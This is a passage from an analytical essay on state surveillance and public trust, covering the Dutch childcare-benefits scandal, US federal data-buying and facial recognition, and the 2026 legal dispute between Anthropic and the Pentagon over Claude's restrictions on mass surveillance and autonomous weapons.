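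The scandal may well have contributed to this fall in trust, but the dates fit badly, and these surveys cannot show how much it contributed. Trust was highest in 2020, the year of the inquiry, although newspapers had been covering the scandal since 2018. Trust probably rose that year because people rallied behind the government in the pandemic, as they did in China, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. The Netherlands also had record-long coalition talks in 2021, a bitter dispute over farm emissions and a sharp rise in prices. Voters as a whole showed no sign of punishing the prime minister's party for the scandal in the March 2021 election.

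No published study appears to compare trust in the state among affected parents with trust among similar parents whom the department left alone. Staff checked only as many high-scoring claims as they had time for, so some families narrowly missed a check that very similar families went through. If enough of the model's old scores survive, researchers could use them to identify and survey both groups. Tyler's work on procedural justice suggests that the checked families would trust the state less, especially if nobody had explained the decision to them.

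The closest measure for the victims themselves is their satisfaction with the compensation process. Parents gave the assessment of their case an average of 7.1 out of 10, and 71 per cent gave it at least a 7. These scores are higher than one might expect after so many missed deadlines, possibly because caseworkers listened to each parent's story and apologised on behalf of the government. But parents can appreciate a considerate caseworker and still distrust the state because of how it treated them.

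Sandra Palmen, the minister now in charge of compensation, was one of the officials who warned early that the department was treating parents unjustly. In October 2026 she had to answer questions about a "data vault" at the finance ministry, which contained sensitive documents that the ministry had not shared with a later parliamentary inquiry. According to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*, she admitted that the ministry should have disclosed the matter sooner, and an independent investigation is under way.

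## Federal surveillance in the United States and the Anthropic contract dispute

Dutch officials scored families using records that the families had supplied or the state already held. American federal agencies also buy data from private companies, which hold far more information about people's movements than most agencies could collect themselves. In 2025 and 2026, immigration officers used both kinds of data to find people to deport. During the same period, the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic, an AI supplier, because the company would not let it use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

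### What people did after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended that programme two years later. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, recalls that after spending billions of dollars the NSA could point to one success, a case involving a donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab.

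The revelations seem to have changed what people read. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from early 2012 to August 2014. Views dropped by about 20 per cent after June 2013, and the trend turned from rising to falling. Page views don't show who stopped reading or why, and interest in terrorism might have faded anyway. But *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2017) found that people in 11 countries also made fewer Google searches for terms that raters thought might get someone into trouble with the American government.

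In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, only 34 per cent of Americans who had heard of the programmes had done anything to hide their information from the government. The drop in page views is still a chilling effect in the strict sense, because reading an encyclopedia article about car bombs was legal throughout.

Ball, who worked on the Snowden reporting, adds that the NSA could not analyse everything it collected in real time. This limit protected people the agency had no particular reason to look at, and AI removes much of that protection.

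### Faces, number plates and phones

In June 2025, the news site 404 Media revealed Mobile Fortify, a phone app for immigration officers. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app compares the face with about 200 million government images, many of them from border crossings. If it finds a match, it returns the person's name, date of birth and immigration status. According to an internal document that 404 Media obtained, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens. Illinois and Chicago alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times.

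This collection is about 10,000 times as large as the London police's watchlists, which gives the software far more chances to make a wrong match. If the software wrongly matched one pair of faces in a billion, a search of 200 million pictures would return a stranger for nearly one in five people who were not in the collection. In Oregon, two scans of the same woman produced two different names. Bennie Thompson, a Democratic congressman, said immigration officials had told his committee that officers could treat a match as definitive and ignore a birth certificate. If they do, a citizen can be detained because of a wrong match and have no obvious way to prove the app wrong.

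Flock Safety, a private company, runs number plate cameras for police in more than 5,000 communities. Police forces can let each other search their records, so one officer can look for a car across much of the country. In May 2025, 404 Media found that local and state police had run more than 4,000 searches that were for federal agencies or appeared to be linked to immigration, although Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no contract with Flock. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, later analysed 12 million searches and found that more than 50 agencies had used the network in connection with protests. These uses were function creep, because towns had mostly bought the cameras to catch car thieves and other criminals.

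ICE has also bought access to location data. Phone apps share their users' locations with advertisers and data brokers. Software called Webloc lets officers pick an area on a map, see which phones were there, and follow those phones elsewhere. Homeland Security's inspector general found in 2023 that ICE and two other agencies had broken privacy rules when they bought such data.

Federal agencies meanwhile began to link their own records. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered them to remove barriers to sharing data, to help find waste and fraud. That summer the Internal Revenue Service gave ICE the addresses of about 47,000 taxpayers. In November a judge blocked further sharing, finding that the agency had probably broken tax confidentiality law. The government also expanded SAVE, a system for checking immigration status, so that states could check the citizenship of everyone on their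 voter rolls. Texas ran more than 18 million voters through it and reported 2,724 "potential noncitizens". In Travis County, about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship when they got their driving licences. Because so few registered voters are noncitizens, a small number of outdated records could account for a large share of the people flagged.

### From lawful pieces to a profile

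Location data can identify people, although data brokers often describe it as anonymous because it has no names attached. It shows where each phone is at night, and property or voter records show who lives there. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of the 1.5 million people whose phone records it examined.

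Facts that nobody treats as secret can do the same. The United States has about 33,000 postcodes with roughly 10,000 people each. Eighty years of birthdays and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations, so the expected number of other people in a postcode who share someone's sex and date of birth is

10,000 / 58,000 ≈ 0.17

Three ordinary facts usually identify one person. Postcodes vary in size, and published estimates of the share of Americans these three facts identify range from about 63 to 87 per cent.

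Computers could do this kind of matching long before language models, but they could not interpret unstructured records such as a person's posts, messages and purchases, so somebody had to go through them to learn anything. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab and colleagues (2023) gave language models the public comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85 per cent of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. Models have improved greatly since then.

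Ball explains that logging in to a delivery service with a social media account, even once, ties the account to a real name and perhaps an address. In Ball's scenario, an agency buys this data, identifies the people behind posts about a protest, finds their contacts and loads their faces into a recognition system. Ball does not claim that the government has done this, but argues that all the necessary technology is already in wide use.

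American law is poorly suited to preventing this because it mostly regulates how the government gets each piece of data. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in the 1970s that people generally lose this protection for information they give to a third party such as a bank. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the court made an exception for phone location records, because months of them reveal so much about a person's life. Police now usually need a warrant to demand these records from a phone company, but agencies have argued that they don't need one to buy similar data that anyone else could buy. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, but the Senate never voted on it.

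Some judges have reasoned that many lawful observations can add up to an unlawful search, but the threshold is unclear. In Norfolk, Virginia, 176 Flock cameras recorded one man's car 526 times in about four and a half months. A federal judge ruled in January 2026 that this was not a search, because the cameras did not capture all of his movements. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies, but it has broad exceptions for law enforcement and for "routine" uses that agencies largely define themselves.

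### What the government says in its defence

Trump campaigned on mass deportation and won, so the government can claim that voters chose the policy these tools serve. Homeland Security says that Mobile Fortify uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited government data. If the app works well, it can also spare citizens a long detention while officers check their identity. One argument for linking databases is that it could reduce fraud, which federal auditors estimated in 2024 cost the government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year. Police also use Flock's cameras to find dangerous people. In December 2025 they used them to trace the car of a man who had shot students at Brown University.

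These are good reasons to have some of these tools, but weaker reasons to keep a citizen's photograph for 15 years or let police search for protesters' cars. An election result is also weak evidence that voters accept a particular method, especially one that journalists revealed only after the vote.

### Polls and cancelled cameras

In 2023, 71 per cent of Americans told Pew that they were concerned about how the government used data about them, up from 64 per cent in 2019. But Americans do not reject surveillance in general. In a Pew survey published in 2022, 46 per cent thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be good for society and 27 per cent thought it would be bad. Both surveys predate Mobile Fortify, as does the 2022 experiment in which a protest example did little to change Americans' views.

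The clearest reaction since then has come from towns and cities. Austin let its Flock contract lapse in 2025, and Evanston, Illinois, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended theirs. Evanston acted after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border officers access to Illinois data. By February 2026, NPR had counted at least 30 localities that had cancelled contracts or switched off cameras since the start of 2025. That is about 0.6 per cent of the communities Flock serves, so most evidently still want the cameras or have not reconsidered them.

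In Beetham's terms, those 30 localities withdrew consent through their elected councils. This is better evidence than a poll because they had to give something up. But the councils' power is limited. Denver's council voted unanimously against extending its contract, and the mayor extended it anyway. No town can cancel Mobile Fortify or stop a federal agency from buying location data.

### Anthropic's two red lines

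Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, could refuse in a way that towns could not, because the military was using its product. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history, much of it undisputed. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. By January 2026, the terms allowed many other uses, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million while both prohibitions were in place.

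That autumn the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that AI changed what surveillance of Americans could do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The two sides were therefore arguing about who would decide how Claude could be used, since no particular surveillance programme was at stake.

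On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even on civilian projects. OpenAI, a rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

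Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two statutes, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the measures before her on 26 March. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation on 8 April. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

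On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to forbid contractors to deal with Anthropic.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk and had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

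| | Section 3252 (San Francisco) | Section 4713 (Washington) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

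Part of the difference comes from the wording. Lin thought it absurd to call a supplier an adversary for openly insisting on contract terms, and read "subvert" as covering secret sabotage. The terms "any person" and "manipulate" are broader. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The objection has merit because every AI developer shapes what its model will do. If that counts as manipulation, the definition could cover any developer, and the Pentagon would be limited only by the requirements that exclusion be necessary and that no milder measure be available.

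The judges also reviewed different actions. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a contractor boycott, announced in posts that called Anthropic "radical left" and arrogant. This made retaliation much easier to prove. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain.

Katsas and Lin also disagreed about the facts. Katsas stressed that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin had looked at what appear to be the same incidents. The first involved the Centers for Disease Control, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that the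 company had no objection. Lin also found that Anthropic could not see, alter or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

Lin's account is more detailed, and the government's conduct is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Officials threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, kept negotiating after calling the company hostile, and later discussed working with it on Mythos, a newer model. But even without suspecting sabotage, the Pentagon could doubt that a model would do everything it asked. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down during an operation. That would be a good reason not to buy Claude, but a weaker one for giving Anthropic a label designed for saboteurs.

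Politics may have mattered too. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* notes that Trump appointed both judges in the majority, while Joe Biden appointed Lin. But the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee.

Both rulings can stand at once, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it while the rest of the government remains free to use Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the request's supporters. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that the court would agree to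 the request because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Who should decide

Trump and Hegseth argued that Anthropic was taking military decisions away from an elected president. Katsas argued more carefully that new weapons carry risks whether or not the military restrains them, and that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Voters did not elect Amodei and cannot remove him if his judgement is bad.

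However, a supplier that refuses a sale does not make the customer's decision. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the government's position, even Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Thayer objects to a company selling a product the military depends on while keeping control over some of its lawful uses.

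This complaint is fair in one respect. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them to request an exception to a red line. Lin saw this as an offer to be flexible. But a company that approves exceptions during an operation is taking part in it, whereas commanders can plan for a fixed prohibition in advance. A government can also see and challenge a prohibition in a contract more easily than one that a developer has trained into a model, though the military tests each model before using it.

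How much a company's refusal restrains the state depends on how many other suppliers there are. When there are several good ones, officials can turn to another, as OpenAI's deal showed, so a refusal barely limits their power. If Anthropic had been the only company with a good enough model, its refusal would have been a real check on surveillance, but also very close to the veto that Hegseth complained of. Supporters of such refusals must therefore accept some private power over elected officials if they want a strong check. If suppliers turn out to be as willing to cooperate as the Stasi's informers were, the check will usually be weak.

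Anthropic's refusal did have the more modest benefit of making the disagreement public. Americans learned that the Pentagon wanted permission to do anything the law allowed, at a time when the law allowed agencies to buy and combine a great deal of data about them. Punishing the company makes the next such disclosure less likely. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the September ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, similarly criticizes the ruling for leaving contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Anthropic and CCIA both have an interest in the outcome, but a supplier that read the rulings would have good reason to keep its objections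 private.

As Lin said, the government was entitled to stop buying Claude. The orders against Anthropic's other customers are much harder to defend, and government lawyers largely stopped defending them. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the lawyers told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, the opposite of what Hegseth had announced.

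Both sides also spoke as if the executive branch were the only elected part of government. Congress never voted on Hegseth's demand for "all lawful uses" or on Anthropic's red lines, and it wrote most of the relevant privacy law before software could analyze all the data an agency buys. Anthropic's restrictions are a poor substitute for legislation because they bind only its own customers, and the company could drop them under new owners or commercial pressure, as it dropped most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. A statute on how agencies may buy and combine personal data would apply to every supplier, and voters could hold the legislators who passed it accountable.
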